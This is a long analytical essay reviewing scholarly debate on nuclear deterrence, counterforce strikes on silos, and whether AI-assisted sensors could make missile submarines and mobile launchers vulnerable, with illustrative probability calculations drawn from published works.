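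Other defenders of the theory blamed the armed forces and the companies that supply them. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, gives an example in Mahnken's *Book Review Roundtable* on *The Revolution that Failed* (2020), by Brendan Rittenhouse Green. From 1974, presidential policy called for options that would spare Soviet cities in a limited nuclear war. In the 1980s two officials discovered that the military's target planners had defined "city" in a way that meant all the cities would have been obliterated even if the president had ordered them spared.

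Green accepts that the planners ignored their instructions, but thinks the episode counts against the theory. The armed forces were attached to a single plan for all-out war, which is close to what a believer in MAD would expect, while civilian leaders kept asking for limited options. Green concludes from declassified records of the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations that leaders chose to compete because they thought competition served their purposes.

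Green offers several reasons why they might have been right. It is often unclear which side is defending the status quo. In a crisis over Berlin then or Taiwan now, both sides could believe they were. Technical improvements can also upset the nuclear balance. And a government that wrongly thinks it is ahead may stand firm in a crisis, while one that correctly sees a stalemate backs down, so each has reason to monitor and manipulate what the other believes. Competition could bring benefits even if the stalemate held, for instance by reassuring allies or pushing the Soviet Union to spend more in areas where it spent badly. Green does not think the United States ever escaped the stalemate, but he thinks it came close.

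Keir Lieber and Daryl Press offer a simpler explanation in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020). They argue that governments keep competing because an arsenal that could survive an attack today may not survive one in 20 years. A government that fears this will care whether its rival is growing richer, since wealth pays for better sensors and missiles. It will also value allies, who can contribute money and bases.

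Craig and Amadae (2021) reply in *The myth of the nuclear revolution*, a review of the book, that Lieber and Press confuse military planners with political leaders. The American armed forces made plans to win a nuclear war throughout the Cold War. But when war seemed possible over Berlin and Cuba, American presidents made major concessions to avoid it, even though the United States then had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union. After Cuba, leaders on both sides avoided direct confrontation.

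Craig and Amadae also reject the idea that a policy must be rational if governments follow it for decades. The United States refused to recognise communist China for thirty years and treated the survival of South Vietnam as a vital interest for about twenty, then abandoned both positions. They also point out that President Carter endorsed a strategy of fighting a nuclear war in 1980 although no new Soviet weapon had forced him to. Green's archival evidence somewhat weakens this last point. American intelligence had warned repeatedly that Soviet leaders were building deep shelters for officials and might believe that a nuclear war was survivable. A new belief about an adversary can be a strategic reason to change policy, even if no weapon has changed.

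Sagan objects to judging the theory by how governments behaved. Jervis, Waltz and Glaser were advising governments to stop competing and knew that they were ignoring the advice, so the continued competition doesn't refute the theory. Green answers that anyone who calls a policy irrational still has to explain why intelligent people adopted it, and he found little evidence for the usual explanation, pressure from the armed forces and industry. His answer weakens the theory as an account of history, but it doesn't settle whether the competition made anyone safer.

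### Was the Soviet Union ever secure?

The Soviet Union of the late 1970s and 1980s is the hardest case for the theory, because its leaders were afraid despite having thousands of strategic warheads. Austin Long, writing in Gavin's roundtable while an adviser to the US Joint Staff, quotes a secret American review, declassified in 2015, which described the Soviet force of the late 1970s, with over 7,000 strategic weapons, as having been "highly vulnerable" to a surprise attack. In a 1980s memorandum, a Soviet defence adviser estimated that the land-based missile force could hit 80 targets in retaliation, when 200 were required, and expected it to be able to hit only 150 by 2000. Long adds that Soviet submarines, air defences and command systems suffered from poor technology.

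Jervis had assumed that neither superpower would let the other gain a decisive lead, and that the Soviet Union could match any important American system. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet general staff, disagreed. He said that modern military power depended on computers, and that small children in America played with them while the Soviet defence ministry did not have one in every office. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union was probably spending between 16 and 25 per cent of its national income on the military competition, while the United States was spending at most 7 or 8 per cent.

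In 1983 Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, warned that the Americans might soon be ready to "take the fatal step" and ordered the intelligence services to look for signs of a surprise attack. Long concludes that MAD can weaken after it has been established, but he concedes that trying to weaken it was risky. Mikhail Gorbachev responded to a losing competition with reform, but a more hawkish leader might have gone to war.

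Jervis accepted much of this. He wrote that he and Waltz had simply assumed both sides could easily keep a secure second strike, which had been untrue for the Soviet Union. But he thought leaders on both sides still behaved as though all-out war would be an unimaginable disaster, and that this mattered more for international politics than what their weapons could do. D'Ambruoso (2021), in *Long Live the (Nuclear) Revolution*, likewise defends the theory as an important explanation of how nuclear-armed states behave. He argues that beliefs have come to matter more because nuclear wars now take place only in officials' minds.

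The Soviet memorandum supports both camps, depending on how much damage is enough to deter. Its author thought 80 targets far too few, while Bundy would have considered ten cities more than enough. The Soviet Union was insecure by its own planners' measure, but the United States was still deterred, if it needed deterring at all.

Glaser takes a position between Jervis and the critics. He thinks a rich and technically capable power can probably preserve MAD, but only by responding to its rival's actions. How hard it has to work depends on how long its advantages will last. Jervis wrote that a shield against nuclear attack was impossible "in this century if not forever", and Glaser points out that the difference matters. A government that expects a shield to be impossible for only twenty years has reason to start preparing now.

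### How accurate missiles made silos vulnerable

Lieber and Press (2017) argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* that technology has been eroding all the usual ways of protecting nuclear weapons. Better accuracy undermines hardening, better sensors undermine concealment, and arms reductions since the Cold War have left attackers fewer targets to destroy. Their evidence is strongest for silos, because silos do not move and the outcome of an attack on them can mostly be calculated.

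Suppose that an attacker fires a working warhead at a silo, and that such warheads scatter around the target in a bell curve, equally in every direction. The chance that the warhead destroys the silo is

1 − 0.5^((LR/CEP)^2).

LR is the lethal radius, the greatest distance from the silo at which the explosion would still destroy it. It depends on the power of the warhead and the strength of the silo. CEP is the "circular error probable", the radius of the circle around the target within which half the warheads would land. If the two distances are equal, the warhead has a 50 per cent chance of destroying the silo.

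The square in the formula makes accuracy very valuable. A warhead with a lethal radius of 200 metres has a 16 per cent chance of destroying the silo if its CEP is 400 metres, a 50 per cent chance if its CEP is 200 metres, and a 94 per cent chance if its CEP is 100 metres. The lethal radius grows roughly with the cube root of explosive power, so halving the CEP raises the chance of destroying the silo about as much as making the bomb eight times as powerful.

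For most of the Cold War, submarine missiles were too inaccurate for this kind of attack. If a submarine is slightly wrong about its position when it fires, its missile will miss by a similar distance. In the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a 2017 summary of their article, Lieber and Press estimate that an American submarine-launched warhead had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985. By 2017, better navigation and guidance had raised this to about 90 per cent. Land-based missiles improved less because they were already more accurate. Ludvik (2017) reports in *Article Review 88* that, by Lieber and Press's calculations, about a quarter of land-based missiles and virtually all submarine missiles would have missed a silo in 1985, but none would have missed in 2017.

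Some of the improvement came from small changes. Green singles out a new fuse for the W76, a submarine-launched warhead. This kind of fuse adjusts the height of the explosion, so a warhead that would have overshot a silo can explode above it instead. The Navy fitted the fuse to existing warheads, so an opponent counting American missiles or submarines would see no difference.

### An attack on 200 silos

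Suppose an attacker aims two warheads at each of a country's 200 missile silos. If each warhead has a 9 per cent chance of destroying its silo, a silo survives both with a probability of 0.91 × 0.91, or about 83 per cent, and about 166 silos survive on average. If each warhead has a 90 per cent chance, a silo survives with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent, and two survive on average. In that case, the chance that none survives is 0.99^200, or about 13 per cent.

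| Chance that one warhead destroys a silo | Warheads per silo | Warheads used | Silos surviving, on average | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 2 | 400 | 166 | Practically zero |
| 80% | 2 | 400 | 8 | About 1 in 3,500 |
| 80% | 3 | 600 | 1.6 | 20% |
| 90% | 2 | 400 | 2 | 13% |
| 90% | 3 | 600 | 0.2 | 82% |

Improvements since 1985 have turned an attack on 200 silos from a pointless one into one that would destroy almost all of them, though it would usually still fail to disarm the defender. This result depends heavily on the estimated chance that each warhead destroys its silo. If that chance is 80 per cent instead of 90, four times as many silos survive an attack with two warheads each, and the attacker has practically no chance of destroying them all.

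Lieber and Press say that a plausible strike could eliminate 200 silos. By this arithmetic, the attacker would need at least three warheads per silo to be reasonably confident. Cold War planners doubted that they could use so many, because a warhead that missed the silo would still explode, and the blast and debris could destroy or deflect the ones behind it. They called this fratricide. Ludvik reports that Lieber and Press think accuracy has solved this problem, because a warhead that works now destroys the silo, and one that fails does not explode and so does not endanger the next. Using three warheads on each of the 200 silos would take 600, about a third of those the United States has deployed.

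The calculation assumes that failures are independent. An attacker cannot be sure of that, so the risk of shared failures, which threatens a small arsenal, can also protect it. Leitenberg (1985) counted reliability among the main constraints on a counterforce attack. If a fault in one type of fuse disabled every warhead that had it, aiming a third warhead with that fuse at each silo would not help. The attacker could guard against this by using different types of missile, but it would still have to predict how hundreds of missiles would perform at once from tests of a few at a time.

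A defender that launches on warning may also get its missiles out before the warheads arrive. It can also add silos. Suppose that exactly 100 of China's 320 or so DF-31B silos hold missiles and the attacker can't tell which. Aiming two warheads at every silo would take about 640, of which about 440 would fall on empty silos. If each warhead had a 90 per cent chance of destroying its silo, one loaded silo would survive on average, and there would be a 37 per cent chance that none did. The empty silos would use up a large part of the attacker's arsenal, though they wouldn't make any particular missile more likely to survive.

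Accuracy may also reduce the number of people a first strike would kill. An accurate warhead can destroy a silo with less explosive power, and it can explode high enough to draw up little soil that would fall back as radioactive dust. Lieber and Press wrote in an earlier article that some such attacks would create virtually no fallout. Ludvik thinks this makes a first strike more attractive, especially in a crisis. But the attacker's accuracy would not reduce the number of people killed if a surviving missile reached a city.

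### Weapons that are not in silos

A country that keeps all its weapons in silos is now much more vulnerable to the United States than it would have been in 1985. Most nuclear powers do not, so the broader claim about disarming strikes depends on whether an attacker can find submarines and mobile launchers. Ludvik finds the evidence for this weaker. Lieber and Press had to rely on American successes against Soviet submarines in the Cold War, because current capabilities are secret. They also acknowledge that their study of North Korean roads does not apply to countries the size of Russia or China.

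In *Correspondence* (2019), a published exchange with Lieber and Press, Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas object that Lieber and Press's 2017 article gives no valid technical reason to think American missile submarines are becoming vulnerable. No amount of processing can recover a sound that has faded into the noise of the ocean, yet Lieber and Press had assumed that further progress in listening equipment and data processing would help to find submarines in future because both had helped to find Soviet ones. Snyder and Pelopidas say that any serious assessment has to begin with the greatest distance at which a submarine can be detected, and that Lieber and Press did not estimate it.

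The objection is sound, but Lieber and Press can accept most of it. They say in the Belfer Center summary that the most powerful countries should still be able to deploy forces that would survive. They mainly predict that the gap between strong and weak nuclear powers will widen, which is compatible with both a very quiet American submarine and a noisy North Korean one that the US Navy can follow. To refute this prediction, a critic would have to show that poor countries can hide their weapons too. The objection does count against their more general statement that survival through concealment "can no longer be assumed".

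### Two cities or twenty?

A rich country that can destroy most but not all of a rival's arsenal has to decide whether doing so is worthwhile. Suppose retaliation would destroy twenty of its cities if it did not attack the rival's forces, and two if it did. Supporters of damage limitation say that saving eighteen cities would be an enormous benefit. Critics say that no leader would knowingly accept the loss of two, so the ability to save the others would not change anyone's behavior in a crisis, and that acquiring it makes war more likely.

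The United States has long sought the ability to escape mutual vulnerability. Jervis came to recognise that American leaders had hoped to escape MAD more strongly than he had realised. The armed forces wanted the least terrible outcome if war broke out, while civilian leaders were more interested in the bargaining advantage. He wrote that it was easy for theorists to say superiority did not matter, but that this seemed irresponsible to those in charge. One school of thought, described in the International Security Studies Forum's *Roundtable 13-9*, goes further and defines winning a nuclear war as limiting the damage to a militarily and politically significant degree.

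Saving cities would be worthwhile in itself if war came. Whether it would also give a government an advantage in a crisis depends on how its leaders weigh the losses. In the earlier brinkmanship example, a great power with a prize *V* of 5 and a loss *L* of 100, taken here to mean twenty cities, could accept a risk of war of up to *V* / (*V* + *L*), or about 5 per cent. If losing two cities is a tenth as bad, *L* falls to 10 and the acceptable risk rises to 33 per cent. But if the first two cities account for most of the loss, so that *L* is 70, the acceptable risk is still only 7 per cent.

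Critics of damage limitation believe something like the second version. Green persuaded Jasen Castillo, a contributor to Mahnken's roundtable, that the United States might have escaped complete destruction in a war with the Soviet Union. Castillo still doubts that this gave it much leverage, and quotes his mentor Roger Molander's view that the threat of one nuclear weapon exploding over Washington during working hours is "enough of a deterrent to focus the mind". Green replies that leverage also depends on what the weaker side fears. If it thinks the United States might strike first as a crisis gets worse, it has a reason to back down, even if the Americans would suffer too. Green admits that nobody can know in advance how much superiority this would take.

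The case for damage limitation also rests on America's alliances. The United States has promised to defend countries much closer to its rivals than to itself. Green thinks the rival will care more in most such disputes, so American leaders would have to make up for weaker resolve with greater military strength. Against a nuclear-armed opponent, that ultimately means nuclear superiority. He therefore tells people who want to avoid an arms race to first consider which commitments the United States could give up. Jervis thought superiority was unnecessary for defending allies, because any war in Europe would risk getting out of control whatever the balance of weapons.

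Critics worry most about what damage limitation would do in a crisis. Suppose a leader believes that the enemy will attack with probability *q*. If striking first means losing two cities and being struck first means losing twenty, striking first is better on this crude measure whenever *q* is above 10 per cent. If striking first would only reduce the loss from twenty cities to nineteen, *q* would have to be above 95 per cent. A leader who could limit the loss to two cities might therefore attack on a modest suspicion. The weaker side can do the same calculation, and has a reason to use its weapons before it loses them. Castillo calls this condition "mutually assured retaliation" and considers it less stable in a crisis than MAD, in which striking first achieves nothing.

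Some counterforce capabilities may have made a surprise attack less likely to succeed. Sagan argues that American success in tracking submarines pushed many Soviet boats back towards their own coast. Missiles fired from there would have taken longer to arrive, which would have given American bombers and command aircraft more time to take off. Green accepts the general point but notes that some Soviet submarines that threatened the bombers kept patrolling off America's coasts throughout.

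The two camps also disagree about whether restraint would achieve anything. Lieber and Press argue that counterforce might deter weak countries from escalating a conventional war but could also provoke arms races and dangerous ways of deploying weapons. They still conclude that the United States should improve its capabilities and avoid reducing its arsenal. They reason that it will build the same sensors and precision weapons for conventional war whatever its nuclear policy, so rivals will feel threatened anyway. Glaser replies that a country can preserve its own ability to retaliate without trying to take away its rival's. If it would remain highly vulnerable in any case, it may reasonably decide that a slight advantage is not worth the hostility it would provoke.

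China is the main test. Craig and Amadae argued in 2021 that China would base its nuclear decisions entirely on what the United States did, and that an American attempt to make Chinese forces vulnerable would probably start an arms race that China had long preferred to avoid. China has since expanded its arsenal rapidly. This fits their argument, but Lieber and Press also expected China to build up, as part of a normal effort to obtain a secure second strike. We could tell the two accounts apart only if we knew whether China would have stopped at a few hundred warheads had the United States been less threatening.

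The build-up has made damage limitation harder. Narang and Pranay Vaddi, both former officials, discuss why the United States retains this objective and how China's growing arsenal complicates it in the podcast *Talking about Our recent FA article on "Nuclear Hurricane"* (2025). If the attacker's chance of destroying each weapon stays the same, doubling the number of weapons doubles the number that survive. The attacker may then lose four cities instead of two.

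James Lebovic's *The False Promise of Superiority* (2023) argues against the pursuit of nuclear superiority. He says strategists focus on what an opponent could do, because weapons are easy to count, and neglect what it is likely to do. In Shimko, Avey and colleagues' *Roundtable Review 16-33* (2025), several reviewers find his criticism of superiority persuasive but wanted a clearer alternative. Lebovic replies that "no absolute or relative markers" could settle the choice between a minimal arsenal and a maximal one. Mark Bell, another critic of the theory of the nuclear revolution, expects American policymakers to keep pursuing superiority whether or not Lebovic is right.

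Most of this debate concerns rivals that can destroy each other. Glaser points out that the nuclear revolution argument against counterforce weapons and missile defence doesn't automatically apply when the weaker side, such as North Korea, can do only limited damage. The United States might be able to limit the harm from North Korea to a tolerable level, and it might gain bargaining power from the attempt, though Glaser considers this very risky unless US protection is perfect.

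A vulnerable arsenal can become a liability once fighting starts. Avey describes Lieber and Press's view that the small Soviet arsenal of the 1950s made an American attack less likely in peacetime, but gave the United States a strong reason to strike that arsenal first if war broke out. American war plans of the time did call for an overwhelming pre-emptive strike if the Soviet Union seemed about to attack.

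Ludvik replies that small nuclear powers have always lived with doubts about whether their weapons would survive. Stronger enemies have considered disarming them, but have decided against it in every crisis so far. He attributes this restraint mainly to fear of a conventional war, and also to allies, norms and geography. Technology could weaken some of these restraints. South Korea and Japan would have less reason to object to an American strike on North Korean missiles if it spread little fallout, but Seoul would still be within range of North Korean artillery.

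## Could AI find missile submarines?

Accurate missiles threaten silos because the attacker knows where they are, but are no use against a submarine the attacker can't locate. AI could help to find submarines by getting more information out of sensor data, or by running far more sensors than human crews could manage. Researchers disagree widely about how much this could help. Some expect slow improvement in one type of sonar, while others expect submarines to be unable to hide anywhere by the 2050s.

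### Why submarines are hard to find

Radar can detect an aircraft hundreds of kilometres away but is almost useless under water. Electromagnetic waves, which include radio and light, penetrate seawater by a few centimetres to about 100 metres, according to *Climate Change and Military Power*, a study of how warming affects sonar. Sound can travel tens or hundreds of kilometres, and sometimes thousands, so navies hunt submarines mainly with sonar. Passive sonar picks up the submarine's own noise, while active sonar sends out a pulse and detects the echo.

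But sound travels unevenly underwater, because differences in temperature and salinity bend it and the seabed scatters and absorbs it. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) describes measurements off the Chinese island of Hainan in which a small change of direction altered the loss of sound by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Background noise in the deep South China Sea also varies by a factor of 100 between winter and summer.

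Modern submarines add very little to the ocean's background noise when they move slowly. Chinese naval researchers estimated how far away American and Japanese equipment could detect Chinese submarines in the Miyako Strait, a passage to the Pacific about 250 kilometres wide. They estimated that a long array of microphones on the seabed could detect a fast submarine 50 to 90 kilometres away, but a slow one only 5 to 63 kilometres away. An array towed behind a ship might have to come within a kilometre or two of a slow submarine to detect it. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, and Stefanick cites such collisions as evidence that submarines have difficulty hearing each other.

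### From one contact to a disarmed fleet

An attacker has to detect a signal in the noise, identify its source as a missile submarine rather than a trawler or a decoy, and track the submarine as it moves. For a disarming strike, the attacker must track every missile submarine at sea at the same time and destroy them all before any can fire.

False alarms make missile submarines harder to find. Suppose a sensor network covers 3 million square kilometres, roughly the area in which Stefanick assumes Russian missile submarines patrol. If it divides the sea into squares ten kilometres across and checks each one every hour, it makes 720,000 checks a day. If one check in 10,000 gives a false alarm, the network will report 72 non-existent submarines a day, when there may be only five real ones. Operators can make the system less sensitive, but it will then miss more real submarines. Stefanick notes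 that if false alarms become too dense, tracking software can lose its targets even with unlimited computing power.

Once the attacker loses contact, the area it has to search grows with the square of the time. A submarine that moves at speed *v* for a time *t* could be anywhere in a circle of area

π(*vt*)².

A submarine travelling at 5 knots could be anywhere in a circle of about 270 square kilometres one hour after it was detected. After 24 hours the circle would cover about 155,000 square kilometres, which is more than the area of England. Pimpale estimates in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* (2026) that a one-megaton nuclear depth charge would destroy a modern submarine within 2.25 miles, or 3.6 kilometres. To bombard the whole circle, an attacker would need at least seven such weapons after an hour and nearly 3,800 after a day, which is more than the entire American nuclear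 stockpile.

Stefanick also works out how long a search would take. In his example, ten American attack submarines look for five missile submarines, each of which patrols its own area of 600,000 square kilometres. He makes things easy for the hunters by assuming that they know the five areas, detect everything within ten kilometres, have no false alarms and meet no resistance. If the missile submarines stayed still, the search would take 63 days. But they move, and can slip into water that the hunters have already searched, so the chance of finding any one of them after *t* days is roughly

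1 − e^(−*t*/63).

After 180 days, the chance of having found each submarine is about 95 per cent, and the chance of having found all five is about 77 per cent (0.95^5). After 60 days, the chance of having found all five is only about 10 per cent. For a disarming strike, the hunters would also have to follow each submarine they found until they had found the last.

### What AI could add to each kind of sensor

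In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (2026), Eli Sanchez, a nuclear engineer who studied the problem at MIT, assesses the technologies most discussed in this debate. He finds that only one, AI applied to passive sonar, can improve detection, and only incrementally. He thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades.

A neural network trained on recordings might recognise a faint pattern that older software or a tired operator would miss. It could also let uncrewed vessels interpret sonar themselves, as CIMSEC's *A Roadmap to Successful Sonar AI* points out. However, passive sonar has few civilian uses to attract private investment. The networks described in published research still perform worse as the signal weakens relative to the noise, according to Stefanick, and the best results come from combining them with models of ocean physics.

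Suppose AI brought an evolutionary improvement that let a sonar detect sounds ten times fainter. If sound spread evenly in all directions, its intensity would fall with the square of the distance, so the sonar's range would grow by a factor of the square root of ten, or about three. Stefanick's 180-day search would then take about 57 days. That would be a large gain for a navy, but the search would still be far too slow for a surprise attack. The gain might not last, because noise in the Barents Sea, where many Russian submarines patrol, has recently been rising about tenfold every ten years as shipping increases. Even Pimpale, who is much more optimistic about AI than Sanchez, suspects that better sonar alone would leave missile submarines with the advantage.

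A Chinese study published in August 2025 described an AI system that could track even the quietest submarines, according to National Security Journal. Meng Hao, the engineer the journal cites, emphasised rapid decision-making, which would help a crew to exploit a contact but would not make a faint sound easier to detect.

Active sonar can find a submarine that makes no noise. Pimpale puts the range of low-frequency sets at 50 to 100 kilometres, and the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, at 100 miles or more. AI could help to tell a submarine's echo from a rock's. But the sound weakens on the way out and again on the way back, so on the simple assumption that its intensity falls with the square of distance, doubling the range takes 16 times the power. The submarine can also hear the pulse from much further away than the searcher can hear the echo, which gives it a chance to leave.

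A submarine's steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, but the distortion fades with the cube of distance. Stefanick says that ordinary instruments can detect it at about one kilometre, and that some people claim six kilometres for new quantum sensors. Extending the range from six kilometres to sixty would take a thousandfold gain in sensitivity, and a sensor that sensitive would also pick up more decoys. Sanchez concludes in *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, a summary of his work from 2025, that quantum sensors do not address the problems that currently limit detection.

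Nuclear reactors also emit neutrinos, particles that no shielding can stop. Neutrinos pass through detectors almost as easily, which is why one Japanese detector holds about 50,000 tons of water. Pimpale calls neutrinos a "wildcard" because speculative quantum effects might allow much smaller detectors, though he says it is unknown whether these are physically possible. *Locating nuclear-powered submarines with antineutrinos* (2026) reconsiders the idea in light of better detectors, but acknowledges that the main Cold War study reached a rather negative conclusion.

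Satellites are the most important case, because they could search whole oceans without any earlier indication of where a submarine is. Synthetic aperture radar, which combines many radar echoes into a detailed image, works at night and through cloud. It can sometimes detect the disturbance that a submerged submarine's wake makes at the surface, though not the submarine itself. American and Soviet scientists worked on detecting wakes this way from the 1970s. Chinese simulations, like the American studies that Stefanick has seen, suggest that the chance of detection drops sharply when the submarine is slow or deep, or when the wind is strong. AI might pick out fainter wakes, but missile submarines on patrol usually move slowly and stay deep.

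Lidar works like radar but uses laser light. Pimpale says it can detect submarines within 200 metres of the surface and that China is trying to reach 500. If the light lost half its strength every 30 metres, as it might in very clear water, reaching 500 metres instead of 200 would add 600 metres to the round trip and make the returning light about a million times weaker. Clouds also block lidar, and they cover between half and nearly four-fifths of the sky over the Taiwan Strait. Pimpale replies that an attacker can wait for a clear day. If each of five submarines had a 50% chance of clear sky above it, independent of the others, all five would be exposed about one day in 32, provided they were also shallow enough.

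AI would also help underwater drones, which have to make their own decisions because radio hardly reaches them. Their main weakness is endurance. A Chinese study found that a large drone with an advanced power source could travel about 2,800 kilometres at 9.3 kilometres per hour. That takes less than two weeks, while a British missile submarine may be away for months. Drones could work in relays, but a drone about to run out of power would need another within signalling range. Stefanick calculates that, even with a generous signalling range of ten kilometres, covering 10 million square kilometres of ocean would take about 100,000 drones, plus more in transit and repair. Pimpale suggests powering the drones with small nuclear reactors instead, but Stefanick thinks quieting the reactors would make the drones almost as expensive as attack submarines.

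### The advantage of home waters

Stefanick mainly argues that most of this technology protects missile submarines more easily than it threatens them. Russia and China keep theirs in "bastions", patrol areas near their own coasts that ships, aircraft, mines and seabed sensors can defend. An American attack submarine that enters a bastion has to stay quiet and rely on passive sonar. The defenders can use active sonar freely, recharge drones nearby and connect their sensors to the shore by cable. They can also train AI on years of recordings from the same stretch of seabed, while the intruder has no such recordings.

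The longer the intruder searches, the more likely the defenders are to find it. If they would detect it at an average rate *a*, and it would detect the missile submarine at a rate *b*, the chance that they succeed first is

*a* / (*a* + *b*).

If their network is three times as fast, they will find the intruder first three times out of four. Adding sensors raises *a*, and adding decoys lowers *b*. A decoy can be as simple as an underwater loudspeaker that plays a recording of a submarine. Russia has designed a drone, the Surrogat, that imitates a submarine and has an advertised range of 1,400 kilometres. An attack submarine that has begun to trail its target can still be detected, because the missile submarine can lead it past friendly sensors, a practice known as delousing.

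The argument applies best to countries with strong navies. Defending a bastion takes air defences, patrol aircraft and attack submarines, which a poor country may not have. Stefanick also expects the United States and its rivals to improve their sensors and software at about the same pace. If one of them got many years ahead, its intruders might defeat the other's defences even in home waters.

### The case for transparent oceans

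The best-known forecast on the other side comes from the Australian National University. Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues (2020), in *Transparent Oceans?*, conclude that by the 2050s sensors will probably be able to see through most of the world's oceans. They expect progress in hiding submarines to reduce the probability only from "very likely" to "likely".

They reached this conclusion by combining expert judgements. At a workshop in 2019, participants listed broad developments that might matter, such as better underwater communication, and gave every outcome the same starting probability. They then judged how strongly each development would promote the others. For example, they thought it "likely", meaning about 75 per cent, that drones could form a dense network of sensors if underwater communication improved enough. Software combined these judgements into an overall probability. The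 result summarises what the experts believed and doesn't rest on the measured range of any sensor.

Rose Gottemoeller, the New START negotiator, makes a similar forecast in *The Standstill Conundrum*. She argues that new sensors and big data analysis may expose both submarines and mobile missiles, so that states could no longer be sure of being able to retaliate. But she thinks states could manage the danger.

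Part of the disagreement is about dates and definitions. Stefanick looks mainly at the next 20 years, while Bradbury and colleagues look to the 2050s and argue that nobody can predict science in detail more than about a decade ahead. Physical limits on today's sensors don't rule out a kind of sensor nobody has thought of. Bradbury and colleagues also call an ocean transparent if sensors can detect large objects in it, while Stefanick asks whether an attacker could follow a whole fleet through a long crisis as the other side jams and deceives its sensors. Both could be right if submarines became easier to detect but remained hard to track.

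Pimpale disagrees more directly with Sanchez. He accepts that no country can find all of another's missile submarines today and that no single technology will make it possible. But he thinks that a country with a large lead in AI could build enough radar and lidar satellites, and combine their data with sonar and drones, within two to four years. The target country could not redesign its submarines that quickly, so they would be vulnerable in the meantime. Sanchez thinks satellite detection would need technical advances far beyond what is plausible in the foreseeable future.

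Sanchez has the better evidence on this point. Pimpale shows that satellites could watch the sea continuously, and argues that AI could make the huge networks this would need affordable. But he does not show that a slow, deep submarine leaves a mark that satellites could reliably identify. More frequent images would help if the mark were faint but regular, because software could combine them, but not if it disappeared among the waves. Pimpale's argument about speed is stronger, because it applies to any breakthrough in detection and something similar has happened before.

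### How the United States tracked Soviet submarines

When the US Navy began exercises with nuclear submarines, it discovered that their reactors and steam machinery made continuous noise, as CSBA's *Is America’s Dominance Below the Seas Coming to an End?* recounts. Passive sonar could detect this noise from far away, and the navy had a head start in using such sonar.

Soviet missiles of the late 1960s and 1970s had short ranges, so the submarines that carried them had to come close to America. Many passed through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where the United States had laid underwater microphones. These used the deep sound channel, a layer of the ocean that can carry sound for hundreds of miles. The microphones gave a rough position, and aircraft and attack submarines then closed in. When longer-range missiles let the Soviet submarines stay near home, the Americans used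 towed microphones and intelligence from tapped naval cables, and sent attack submarines to wait outside Soviet ports.

David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, later said that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were." He said that if a Soviet missile submarine was at sea, an American one was following it. Austin Long and Brendan Green argued more broadly in a 2015 article that American intelligence had important successes against Soviet submarines and that second-strike forces were far more vulnerable than most analysts believed. Nobody tested this in a war, so it is uncertain how many submarines the Americans could have sunk before one fired.

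The advantage did not last. Later Soviet submarines were much quieter, and Stefanick thinks it very unlikely that the United States will regain such a lead over Russia or China. The United States also had 96 attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985, compared with 50 in its whole navy in 2022. Still, the episode shows that a fleet can be vulnerable for years before its owner fixes the problem. Pimpale estimates that a new class of submarine would take five to seven years even with very capable AI, whereas new satellites might take one or two. However, the Soviet Union made tracking harder without waiting for quieter submarines, by fitting longer-range missiles and moving its patrols closer to home.

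### Which fleets are most exposed?

The number of submarines at sea matters as much as how quiet they are. The table shows the chance that an attacker finds every submarine, assuming it has the same independent chance of finding each one.

| Chance of finding each submarine | 1 at sea | 2 at sea | 5 at sea | 8 at sea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 4% | 0.03% | Practically zero |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 3% | 0.4% |
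| 80% | 80% | 64% | 33% | 17% |
| 95% | 95% | 90% | 77% | 66% |

American submarines are the safest. There are 14 of them, they are probably the quietest in the world, and they can patrol tens of millions of square kilometres of the Atlantic and Pacific. Stefanick estimates that searching this area would take about ten times as long as searching a Russian or Chinese bastion. An enemy's best chance would be to follow them from port, and the US Navy guards against that.

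Russia's newest missile submarines may be nearly as quiet as American ones, but they patrol a smaller area. Since Finland joined NATO, their northern bases have been within 200 kilometres of the alliance's territory. Russia depends on its navy and air defences to keep American attack submarines away. If that fails, it also has missiles in silos and on mobile launchers.

China's missile submarines are probably noisier, but James Fanell, a retired American naval intelligence officer, told Congress in 2018 that they were "not so loud" that the navy could be confident of finding them once a crisis had begun. He wanted an American submarine to follow each one from the start of every patrol. In a war over Taiwan, that would take attack submarines away from sinking Chinese ships and protecting aircraft carriers. China's newer JL-3 missile can reach the American mainland from the South China Sea,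 according to Asia Times, so submarines carrying it don't have to pass through the straits where the United States and Japan are listening.

Britain and France have very quiet submarines and the open Atlantic to hide them in, but each may have only one at sea. An enemy could send all its best attack submarines to wait outside a single base and try to follow that one boat. AI could help with this more than with an ocean-wide search, for example by running drones near the port or recognising a particular submarine by its sound. But the British and French navies can watch the same waters, and sending out a second submarine in a crisis would help them a great deal. Detecting submarines by sound could also become significantly harder beyond the Bay of Biscay, according to *Climate Change and Military Power*, which compares simulated sonar conditions in 1970–1999 and 2070–2099.

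According to a summary of Sanchez's article, his reassuring finding applies only to fleets that can survive now, so it does not cover every small nuclear power. India has only occasional patrols by one submarine, and the 700-kilometre range of its K-15 missile limits where that submarine can hide. To threaten a target on a straight coastline, it would have to stay within a semicircle of sea covering about 770,000 square kilometres. A missile with five times the range would give it up to 25 times as much sea to hide in.

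## Could AI find missiles that move on land?

Pakistan and North Korea have no missile submarines on patrol, so their ability to retaliate depends mainly on mobile launchers. China and Russia rely on mobile launchers too. Pimpale considers launchers easier to detect than submarines because a satellite can photograph a launcher on an open road. But a launcher travels among ordinary trucks, can park under any large roof, and is often deep inside a country that foreign aircraft can't safely enter.

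### How launchers survive

Launchers are most vulnerable in their garrisons, whose locations an attacker will usually know. Pimpale says that Russia and China normally keep their launchers in garrison in peacetime. A surprise attack could destroy them there as easily as bombers on an airfield, and the attacker would not need AI to find them. The attacker would have to search for launchers only after they had dispersed.

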